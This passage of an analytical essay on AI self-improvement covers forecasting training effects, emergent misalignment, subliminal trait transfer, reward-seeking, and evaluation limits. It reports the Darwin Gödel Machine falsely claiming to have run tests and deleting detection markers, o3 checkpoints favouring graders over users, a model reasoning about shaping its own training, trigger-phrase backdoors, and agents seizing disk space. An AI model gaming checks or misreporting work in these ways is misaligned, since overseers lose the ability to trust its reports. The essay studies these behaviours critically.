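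This is the best evidence here that a forecast can replace some of the computation. The system must still start the run to make the forecast, and a straight line can't show where the gains will stop. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to be similarly cautious about scaling laws for reward. In a simplified case with one training prompt, the model soon stops getting better at carrying out each reasoning strategy, and it improves further only by choosing valid strategies more often. Simple curves then fit the reward closely, but only over a local range of computing power.

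### Tracing effects to training data

A self-improving model also needs to know which examples to train on. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate what would happen to a model's behavior if one training example were missing:

change in test loss ≈ (1 ÷ n) × test gradient · (H⁻¹ × example gradient)

Here n is the number of training examples, and H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts the example's gradient into a change in the weights. Suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 3, and one of the numbers is 13. With a loss of (weight − number)², the gradient for the 13 is −20 and H is 2. Removing the 13 should move the weight by −20 ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = −0.1. On a test where the right answer is 2, the gradient is 2, so the predicted change in test loss is 2 × −0.1 = −0.2, compared with an actual change of −0.19.

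This is much harder in a real network because H has a row and a column for every weight. For 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did so for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the model's answer rather than its exact words. But a document's influence almost vanished when its key phrases appeared in reverse order, which would be hard to guess from reading it.

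To check such estimates, researchers remove some data, retrain the model and compare the result with the forecast. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report that for large networks, estimates from earlier methods often correlate only weakly with the actual results. Their method is nearly as accurate as any such estimate can be. It calculates how each example affects the final result through every step of training. For each behavior examined, this takes more compute than the training run itself, so the method is more useful for explaining a result than for avoiding a trial.

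A rough estimate of a weight change's effect can still be enough to choose training data. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) compared the gradients of training examples with those of a few examples of the target task and kept the closest matches. Training on the selected 5% of the data often worked better than training on all of it.

### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model might learn to sense which experiments will work, as people who run many of them do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Their system combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on about 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for finding related papers. It was right 77% of the time on the full test. On language-processing ideas, it scored 64.4%, compared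 with 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, without the fine-tuning, did no better than chance.

Much stronger models have appeared since then, so o3's failure is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The fine-tuned model's success is more informative, because it suggests that models can learn from past results to predict the outcomes of experiments. However, choosing the better of two ideas is much easier than predicting everything a given change will do.

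Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, outlines a plan closer to the protein-folding proposal. His organisation, Transluce, plans to train one model on a large collection of experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions about the second's behavior, such as whether it is reward hacking on a particular input. The plan has no results yet, and the questions don't cover how a model would behave after an edit. A self-improving system would also need experiments on weight changes, and would have to keep the collection up to date as the network changed.

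### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed the need for better forecasts in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the reply didn't mention. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or the role of AI. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for and what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none on those questions. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

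Insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. In one control, the user requests in the training data said the code was for a security class, and the model did not become misaligned even though the answers were nearly identical. In another experiment, the training replies contained flaws only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model seemed well behaved unless the prompt contained the phrase. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as very surprising.

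*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of this. It compared GPT-4o's internal signals before and after such training. Several directions in those signals associated with unpleasant characters had become more active, including one it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that direction in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

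This explains how the effect spread but not why training would produce such a broad change. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that they could train a model to give bad advice in a single area, but only by penalising changes elsewhere. The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same amount of movement in the weights. Pretraining had already taught the model to portray careless or malicious people, so gradient descent could achieve most of the required change by making one such character more prominent.

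Some of these effects are now predictable. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activations for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They measured how far a set of training replies lay along each direction, compared with the model's own replies to the same prompts, and used the difference to predict before any training which sets would strengthen the trait. The method is useful and takes little compute, but it works only for traits researchers have already chosen to look for, and they chose malice after people had seen the problem.

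### Subliminal learning

Checking the training text helps even less when the text has no visible connection to the trait it teaches. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it chose the owl 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could also pass through number lists, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

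The trait didn't pass from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. This is hard to explain if the numbers have a hidden meaning that any reader could pick up, but it follows from the mathematics of a small step. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has moved by a small amount T. Its output on some input then differs from the student's by about J × T, where J records how the output depends on each weight. When the student trains to match that output, gradient descent moves it in the direction JᵀJT. Comparing this with the teacher's own movement gives

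T · (JᵀJT) = |JT|²

which is a squared length and so can't be negative. Whatever the input, a small step towards the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher in weight space, and usually moves it closer. If the teacher's movement made it like owls, the student will tend to move that way too. With different starting weights, the same output no longer requires a similar movement, and the argument fails.

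Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the data often did too. Finding the tokens requires running other teachers for comparison, so a developer would again need some idea of which trait to look for.

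Self-improvement often meets the condition that teacher and student share their starting weights. Some methods, including STaR, retrain the original model each round on text from the latest version. Any quirk the latest version has acquired could pass to the new one, even if a verifier has confirmed every answer. By contrast, when a model trains on an unselected sample of its own current output, the weight updates cancel out on average.

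### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning doesn't tell a model how to earn its reward, so predicting the result means predicting which of several successful habits will win. Genetics has a formula for a similar problem, Price's equation, in which a trait spreads in proportion to the covariance between having it and reproducing. For a habit that appears in a share p of a model's attempts, the corresponding quantity is

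p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first.

*Rate or Fate?* works out a related equation for training with an unreliable verifier. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

−J × p² × (1 − p)² × ψ(p)

where ψ(p) is always positive and J is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones. As in the odds calculation for verifiers, wrong answers decline if J is above zero and take over if it is below. The equation therefore predicts the direction of training from a property of the verifier, without any knowledge of the weights. It also predicts slow starts. With ψ held constant, wrong answers decline about 640 times more slowly when they make up 99% of attempts than when they make up half.

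In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations proposed a more general theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The theory expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training as measurable quantities. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

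Training in varied environments could favor general strategies over specific ones, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each practice step doubles the strength of any strategy that succeeds. A skill specific to one environment starts at a strength of 1, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at 1/1,000. After 20 steps in a single environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the specific skill is still 1,000 times stronger. If the 20 steps are spread over 20 environments, each specific skill doubles only once, to 2, while the general habit reaches about 1,050. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, however rare it was at the start. One reader of the paper pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. This seems to be an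 important limit on such predictions, because the theory gives reasons to expect general strategies to spread but doesn't identify which ones. A developer would want some of them, such as arithmetic, to spread.

The model's starting point also matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* notes that rewards usually depend on a model's actions, not the thinking behind them. If an honest motive and a self-interested one lead to the same action, both get the same reward, and the outcome may depend on which motive was more common before training.

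Experiments so far give the hypothesis mixed support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, as predicted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such trend. Differences in the scale or variety of training could explain the different results, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

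In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns across more than 100 training histories and 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the training tasks drove what agents later pursued. This is encouraging, though the agents' environments were simpler than a language model's.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for answers to questions that were mostly about itself. Sixty runs started from the same weights and saw the same prompts in the same order. One model began claiming human feelings, another became a Communist Party loyalist, and another learned to write that its own draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own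 reward with no criteria is an extreme case. Still, without an outside standard, knowing the starting model and the prompts was not enough to predict the result.

### The introspection threshold

A model might be able to predict what changes to its own weights will do better than outsiders can. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own workings. They build on John von Neumann, who noted in the 1940s that machines usually make machines simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have offspring at least as complex as themselves. He proposed that a critical level of complexity separates the two cases. His design for a self-reproducing machine includes a tape that describes the machine. One part builds a new machine from the description, another copies the tape,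 and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine.

Software can do something similar. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable function f that transforms programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program accordingly. By the theorem, some program does all of this to itself.

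An introspective program can provably turn itself into any other program eventually. A partial converse has also been proved, that a self-contained program with this much control over its own modification must contain a complete description of itself. However, no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, which has been proved too. The proofs don't guarantee that performance would rise, and it is still a conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires this kind of introspection.

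The results are probably less of an obstacle for language models than the word "threshold" implies. A system can keep improving without being able to become every possible program, and evolution strategies improve a model that has no description of itself. A computer can also copy weights perfectly, because it stores them as a finite string of digits. This answers a further argument by Zhang and colleagues, that errors would build up because weights are numbers and not symbols, so a model can describe them only approximately. They are right that the weights are far too large to fit in a model's input, but a model with the right tools can read parts of them and run a copy, as Qwen3.8-27B did in SELFWRITE.

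Running a changed copy of the model satisfies the formal requirement of self-simulation, but it is itself a trial of the change, so it saves no compute. Introspection would help only if the model could forecast the result using less compute than running the copy, and Kleene's theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

Zhang and colleagues review experiments with conflicting results on whether models have useful knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on judgments about language and found no such advantage. In another study, models that had acquired a habit through fine-tuning, such as a preference for risk, could often describe it afterwards. This ability would help a system notice an unwanted change, but only after making it.

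In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely later. Their examples don't show whether its predictions were accurate. Accurate predictions would also carry a risk, since a model that knew how training would change it could act to protect its current goals.

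### Trial and error

If prediction is this limited, a system can make changes at random and keep those that help. How long this takes depends on how common helpful changes are. Fifty trials have a 92% chance of finding at least one if 5% of changes help, but a 0.005% chance if one in a million does.

According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), slight random changes to the weights very rarely improve small pretrained models, but a substantial share of them improve large, well-pretrained ones. A method called RandOpt makes many randomly changed copies of a model, keeps those that score best, and combines their answers by vote. It is competitive with standard reinforcement learning, but the selected copies tend to be better at one task and worse at others, so merging them into a single improved model isn't straightforward. Voting also requires running several models for every answer.

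Even a poor forecast can reduce the computing time needed to find helpful changes. Suppose 5 changes in 100 help, and each trial takes 10 hours on a graphics processor. Testing at random would take an average of 200 hours per success. A forecasting method that selects 70% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones would leave an average of 3.5 good changes and 28.5 bad ones. Testing those 32 would take about 91 hours per success. Filtering changes before testing is probably the most useful application of prediction in the near future, and the methods above don't need to be very accurate to do it.

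Small weight changes are quick to test. SEAL, for example, scored each of its self-edits in under a minute. But nobody can try out thousands of full pretraining runs, so developers test ideas on small models and extrapolate with scaling laws, which predict total loss better than particular skills.

Trials also detect only what the tests measure. A system that kept the insecure-code model because it wrote the requested programs would not have detected what else had changed. One way to limit such side effects is to restrict where a change can take effect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied the weight updates from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. They have tested the method only on small models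 with simple monitors, and it still needs a monitor that recognises some of the cheating.

Companies already use trial and error on live products. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that the coding company Cursor tests its Composer model on internal benchmarks every five hours, releases the new version if it has improved, and otherwise discards it. O'Neill added that when developers keep making small updates for a single customer or task, some common training methods cause the model to lose general abilities after several hundred updates. Testing each update separately could easily miss this loss, because the damage from a single update may be too small to detect.

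## Testing the changed model in simulated environments

A system that can't predict what a weight change will do has to make the change, run the new model on some tasks and score the results. Researchers call this fitness evaluation, a term from evolutionary biology. The scores determine which version goes on to the next round, so over many rounds the model gets better at what the test measures, which may differ from what its developers intended.

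The simplest test is a fixed benchmark, a list of questions with stored answers. It becomes less informative with repeated use, because a system that keeps choosing versions by the same list is in effect training on it. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the list also can't measure further improvement. Automatic checkers, such as proof checkers and software tests, stay useful longer because they can mark answers nobody has seen before, but they still need a supply of problems worth solving. Games and code sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a program can delete files or crash without harming anything outside, respond to what the model does over many steps, so they can test planning and recovery from mistakes. Each of these environments takes a lot of engineering and covers a small part of the world. In the newest kind of test, a language model simulates the environment by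 making up what a website or a customer would do next.

### When scoring is cheap and exact

Some of the clearest successes come from systems that change code rather than model weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a collection of programs for a problem. Gemini models propose changes to them, a computer runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

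That score has no sampling error, and a program that gives wrong products fails at once. AlphaEvolve can therefore try many bad ideas and lose only the time it takes to run them. It also contributed slightly to its own development. It made one program in the software that trains Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program, has a noisier score. It is tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs reported in open-source software, where a fix counts if the project's own tests pass. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot, while the underlying model's weights stayed the same. New versions first attempted a few tasks, and only the promising ones went on to longer tests.

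Each SWE-bench repair passes or fails, but the overall percentage is an estimate, because an agent may fix a fault on one attempt and miss it on the next. Tests of weight changes have the same uncertainty, but a worse problem is that a change to the weights could affect anything, so the test has to cover every skill worth keeping. Someone reading a change to the agent's file-viewing tool, by contrast, can see roughly what it might affect.

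### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the old model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new one on 61%. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of tasks required is

tasks per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Here that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.238) ÷ 0.0001, or roughly 37,000 to 38,000 tasks for each model. Telling 70% from 60% takes only about 350, because the requirement grows with the inverse square of the gain.

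Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because only the tasks on which they disagree help show which model is better. The reduction is largest for small weight edits, which change few answers and whose effects are hardest to measure. If the models disagree on 10% of tasks, detecting a one-point difference still takes about 7,800 tasks, far more than most benchmarks contain. Several of SELFWRITE's rounds gained less than one point on 500 problems, which is less than a test of that size can usually detect.

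Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate changes adds an upward bias to the noise in each score. Suppose 100 changes have no effect, and each changed model is scored on 1,000 independent tasks that it passes 60% of the time. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.55 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winning change appears to improve the model by nearly 4 points even though it has no effect.

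| Useless changes tried | False gain with 100 tasks each | With 1,000 tasks each | With 10,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |

A change that really added 2 points would average 62% and would usually score below the luckiest useless change, which would reach about 64%. If the system repeats this selection for five rounds, measures the current model afresh each time and adds up the apparent gains, it reports 19 points of progress for a model that hasn't improved.

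The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain is too large to be explained by luck in selecting the best version. Its run produced 80 versions, and the largest test had 200 tasks, so luck could account for perhaps 9 points. Gains of a point or two in other work often can't be distinguished from luck. Retesting the winning version on tasks that weren't used to choose it corrects for this, but uses up fresh tasks in every round, so an environment that can generate new tasks indefinitely would be very useful.

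### Environments that a language model simulates

A language model can simulate the environment an agent trains in. When the agent clicks "check out" in a simulated shop, for example, the model writes the next page, and at the end it decides whether the order went through, so nobody has to build or host the shop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way with a system called DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Its simulator uses records of real interactions to help it reason about what each action would lead to, and it sets tasks that are hard for the agent at its current level.

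DreamGym beat every method it was compared with by more than 30% on WebArena, a set of working mock websites where ordinary reinforcement learning is awkward to run. In environments better suited to reinforcement learning, agents trained only in simulation matched agents trained in the actual environment. Some further training in the actual environment improved the simulation-trained agents again, with far fewer real interactions than usual.

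In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had models imitate software tools without access to the tools or their data. Open models trained on these simulations outperformed GPT-4o and came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents.

The gains carry over, at least to other test environments. WebArena's sites are mock-ups, and on τ²-Bench a language model plays the customer, so neither result is much evidence of how the model would perform on live websites or with actual customers.

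Long tasks are harder to simulate because errors accumulate. A simulator that gets each step right 98% of the time gets through a 30-step task without an error only 55% of the time. Training also pushes the agent towards exploiting any errors that increase its reward, such as a simulated shop that doesn't charge for purchases.

A simulator can avoid some of this if the model writes the environment once as software instead of improvising each reply. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 such environments, each with a database and, on average, 35 tools. When an agent cancels an order, the change stays in the database. Agents that trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks they hadn't practised on. This seems the better approach for a self-improvement loop, because a bug in a program behaves the same way every time and someone can fix it.

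Neither approach gives the agent facts that the simulating model lacks. A simulated laboratory returns the result the model predicts, so an agent can practise laboratory procedure there but can't discover that the prediction is wrong. In Zenil's terms, the result is an outside signal only if something independent of the model determines it.

### Free disk space as a measure of fitness

Animals evolved without benchmarks, which suggests that models could also be scored by whether they survive. Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*. They argue that a test written by people would mark a superhuman answer wrong, and that a language model can't establish truth from inside its own language. For the second claim they cite the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that certain formal languages can't define their own truth. This argument is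 weak, because Tarski's theorem doesn't stop a model from checking a sum by running a program. Their practical argument is stronger, because running a script written to free disk space shows whether it works, however plausible the script looks.

Alhajir and colleagues propose rewarding the model with a number that has no upper limit and that it can influence but not fake. Their main example is storage space, and they also suggest the value of a trading account and a count of social media followers. Three agents map the computers they can reach, plan how to take over space and write the code. A checker measures the space gained, and the records become training data. They tried GPT and Claude models first and then moved to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, but gave no measurements of whether it improved.

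They also count any trick as a success unless it edits the number itself, and give buying followers and hacking the owner's other trading accounts as examples. This relabels most reward hacking as success without preventing any of it. They concede that the disk-space version would be hard to sell because it is "essentially a predatory operating system".

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of an agent that starts in one of several networked containers, which are small isolated Linux systems. A program generates new containers each time, with different files, permissions and passwords, and the agent has to work out how to reach the others from the one it starts in.

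1. The model writes code to learn something new about its surroundings.
2. It lists strategies for gaining space.
3. It writes and runs code for one strategy. Here and in the first step, it gets three attempts to correct any errors.
4. If the run ends with a net gain in space, every prompt and reply from it goes into the training data. Otherwise the system discards the run.
5. After 4,500 rows, the system adds 500 rows of older programming questions and answers to limit forgetting, and trains a new LoRA adapter on the original model. The adapted model collects the next batch.

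Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through this process, each up to version 13. Up to version 5, all three used every earlier batch. After that, the Terese line kept using every earlier batch, the Miri line used only the three latest, and the Katalin line used the three with the best results. The table shows the average space gained per run, in gigabytes, on separate test runs.

| Line | Version 1 (untrained) | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 8 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
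|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 5.2 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.6 |
| Miri | 5.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Katalin | 7.3 | 7.7 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 9.5 |

The improvement is real, and large for Terese. It also carried over to Windows systems, where the untrained model freed 3.6% of the space and Terese's last version freed 15.7%. Scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 77.6% by two to four points, so the new skill didn't make the models better programmers in general.

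In the test runs, Miri barely improved after version 8, though its last two versions did better while collecting data. Terese made nearly two-thirds of its total gain in the first round. Dodgson and colleagues regard Miri as the breakthrough because it kept improving on a training set of fixed size, and say the design supports "indefinite, human-free improvement", but these results don't bear that out.

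The comparison between the three lines is also weak because each training rule was run only once. At version 5 all three lines had received the same treatment, yet Terese was gaining almost twice as much space as Miri. Chance could have produced much of the later difference too.

Katalin's collapse looks more meaningful. Dodgson and colleagues attribute it to mixing strategies that had each worked under different conditions, and they take the second bad version as a sign that the decline was genuine. But versions 12 and 13 were trained on the same three batches, so the second failure mostly confirms that this mixture was bad.

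Over the rounds, the share of Terese's code that eventually ran rose from 26% to 88% on the test runs, but strangely, the share that worked at the first attempt fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because error messages carry information and debugging gives them more chances to explore. The fourth step suggests a simpler explanation. A successful run with no errors adds three rows to the training data, while one that needs two corrections adds five, including the faulty drafts. Training on those rows teaches the model to write faulty drafts, whether or not they help. Comparing these models with ones trained only on the final, working code would show which explanation is right.

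### Does survival avoid a human-chosen goal?

The system prompt gives the model its goal, which is to find and free space for future backups. People also chose storage as the measure, built the containers, and decided to keep any run with a net gain in free space. Because that is the only condition, the method is much like STaR, with disk space in place of correct answers.

A model's survival also doesn't depend on its results. When Katalin's version 12 lost nearly half its predecessor's performance, the pipeline went on to version 13. If the agent breaks the containers so badly that it can't use them, the system generates new ones. The agent can therefore continue after destroying the environment it depends on, which would be fatal in nature.

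Earlier papers also treated survival as a score. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) derived a reinforcement learning method from the probability of surviving many consecutive steps. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adapted Atari games so that an agent "died" when its opponent landed a punch in Boxing or when it let the ball past in Pong. In the survival experiments, some agents avoided death by exploiting flaws in the environment's design. This contradicts the claim by Dodgson and colleagues that selection by survival makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. Unlike an organism's death, death in software has to be defined by somebody, and an agent can exploit differences between the definition and what its author meant.

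Free disk space is still a good verifier because it is exact and takes little compute to measure, and persuasive writing can't increase it. But it is very narrow, and anyone who wanted the model to improve at something else would need another measure.

### Models that test and judge themselves

*S3Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research team and others, tests how far a model gets without ever seeing its score. The model plays seven text-based games under forgiving rules and predicts the reward for each move. It then learns from this self-scored play and is tested on stricter versions of the same games. In Minesweeper, for example, it has two extra lives while practising and none in the test.

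The researchers updated the weights of Qwen3-8B by training it on its own play, keeping moves it had rated highly and dropping or correcting the rest. Over 19 updates, its score on Trust Evolution, a game of cooperation and betrayal, rose from 0 to as high as 30 and was above zero after all but one update. Its score on Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed at exactly 6, which suggests that the model had started losing the same way every time. Its chess and Snake scores improved slightly or temporarily. Its scores on Minesweeper, Tetris and a number puzzle stayed at zero, perhaps because it succeeded too rarely to learn from its play.

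With larger commercial models, the researchers did not change the weights and instead put past games into the prompt, either in full or as a summary the model had written. Neither format was reliably better than the other. Summaries helped GPT-5.5 a great deal at chess but eliminated most of its improvement on Plants vs. Zombies. One measure in these comparisons counts the time a score spends above its starting point and ignores the time below it, so a score that only fluctuates would also register as improvement.

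Across more than 116,000 moves, the commercial models' predictions of whether a move would earn a reward matched the hidden scorer's results 50% of the time in chess and 88% in Plants vs. Zombies. The 88% is less impressive because most moves earn nothing, so a model that always predicted no reward would usually be right. In chess, which requires tracking many pieces at once, the models wrongly predicted a reward on 36% of moves.

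Models did not improve more after stretches of play that they had judged accurately (correlation −0.01). Each test used only three games, so a weak link would be hard to detect, but a strong one should have shown up. *S3Gym* concludes that a model also needs the separate skill of turning a correct judgment into a better way of playing.

### When the model games the test

A model that can't see its score can't easily cheat to raise it, but a self-improving system has to use the score somewhere, and then it can benefit from reward hacking. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers noticed that the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't, and asked it to fix this. They used markers in the agent's logs to detect false claims, and one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

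Even occasional cheating can decide which version a system keeps. Suppose version A solves 60% of tasks honestly and never cheats. Version B solves 58% honestly and cheats undetected on a tenth of the rest, so it scores 62.2%. The system keeps B, the worse model, and the next round starts from a version that cheats. Testing on more tasks doesn't help, because the difference in scores comes from cheating rather than chance.

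Fresh tasks may not help either if the model has learned to work out what a grader will reward. In the experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 described earlier, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) found that later versions sided more with their grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users. A held-out test also has a grader, so a model like that could score better on tasks it had never seen while serving its users worse. The same trend was not found in Olmo 3, so it isn't universal, but the o3 finding is a good reason to judge some results by a method that the loop never uses for selection.

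### What is getting harder to measure

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate assumes a curve like

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

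Tasks much shorter than a model's horizon add little to the estimate of it. Under this curve, the information a task provides is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a task the model passes half the time provides about 13 times as much as one it passes 98% of the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and that those results added almost nothing to the estimate. The long tasks are the informative ones, but there have been few of them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models of the time, so passing one or two more raised a model's estimated horizon considerably.

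The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

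The units aren't equal either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that a higher score usually means a better model but doesn't show how much better. This matters for self-improvement because judging whether gains are shrinking requires comparing their sizes. A model that gains 10 points in one round and 5 in the next may have improved more in the second.

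Test results also overstate how well models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success, as extrapolated from METR's chart, with figures from internal use at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios don't mean much because the figures cover different tasks, but gaps that large make a high test score poor evidence that a model will do as well in a company's own research.

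When a model reaches the top of the available tests, developers ask people to judge its capability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that this happened with Opus 4.6, which reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a certain level of capability. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. The survey was sensible, but a self-improving system can't run one without bringing people back into the loop.

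Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. This weakness may not last, because newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

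For now, models are weak at designing new tests, the job a self-improving model would most need to do for itself, since each round of improvement makes old tests less useful. Practice in a simulator won't easily fix this. Scoring a choice of research direction requires knowing which directions will succeed, and the research hasn't been done yet. The same problem applies to deciding which of two surprising results to follow up, and to advice whose consequences take years to appear. People judge such things slowly and often disagree, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

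## What each round costs and whether gains compound

Even a system that judged its successors perfectly would have to train them. In 2023, sceptics of runaway self-improvement argued that training would be too slow for it to happen. Weights trained for one architecture generally don't work in another, so a model that designs a better architecture still has to train a successor from scratch, with a huge amount of text and computing power. The sceptics therefore thought it very unlikely that a language model could go through many generations in a day, and that people would probably notice the training runs. Their argument limits the speed of self-improvement, perhaps to one generation every few weeks or months, but it doesn't limit the total improvement over many generations.

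### Retraining from scratch

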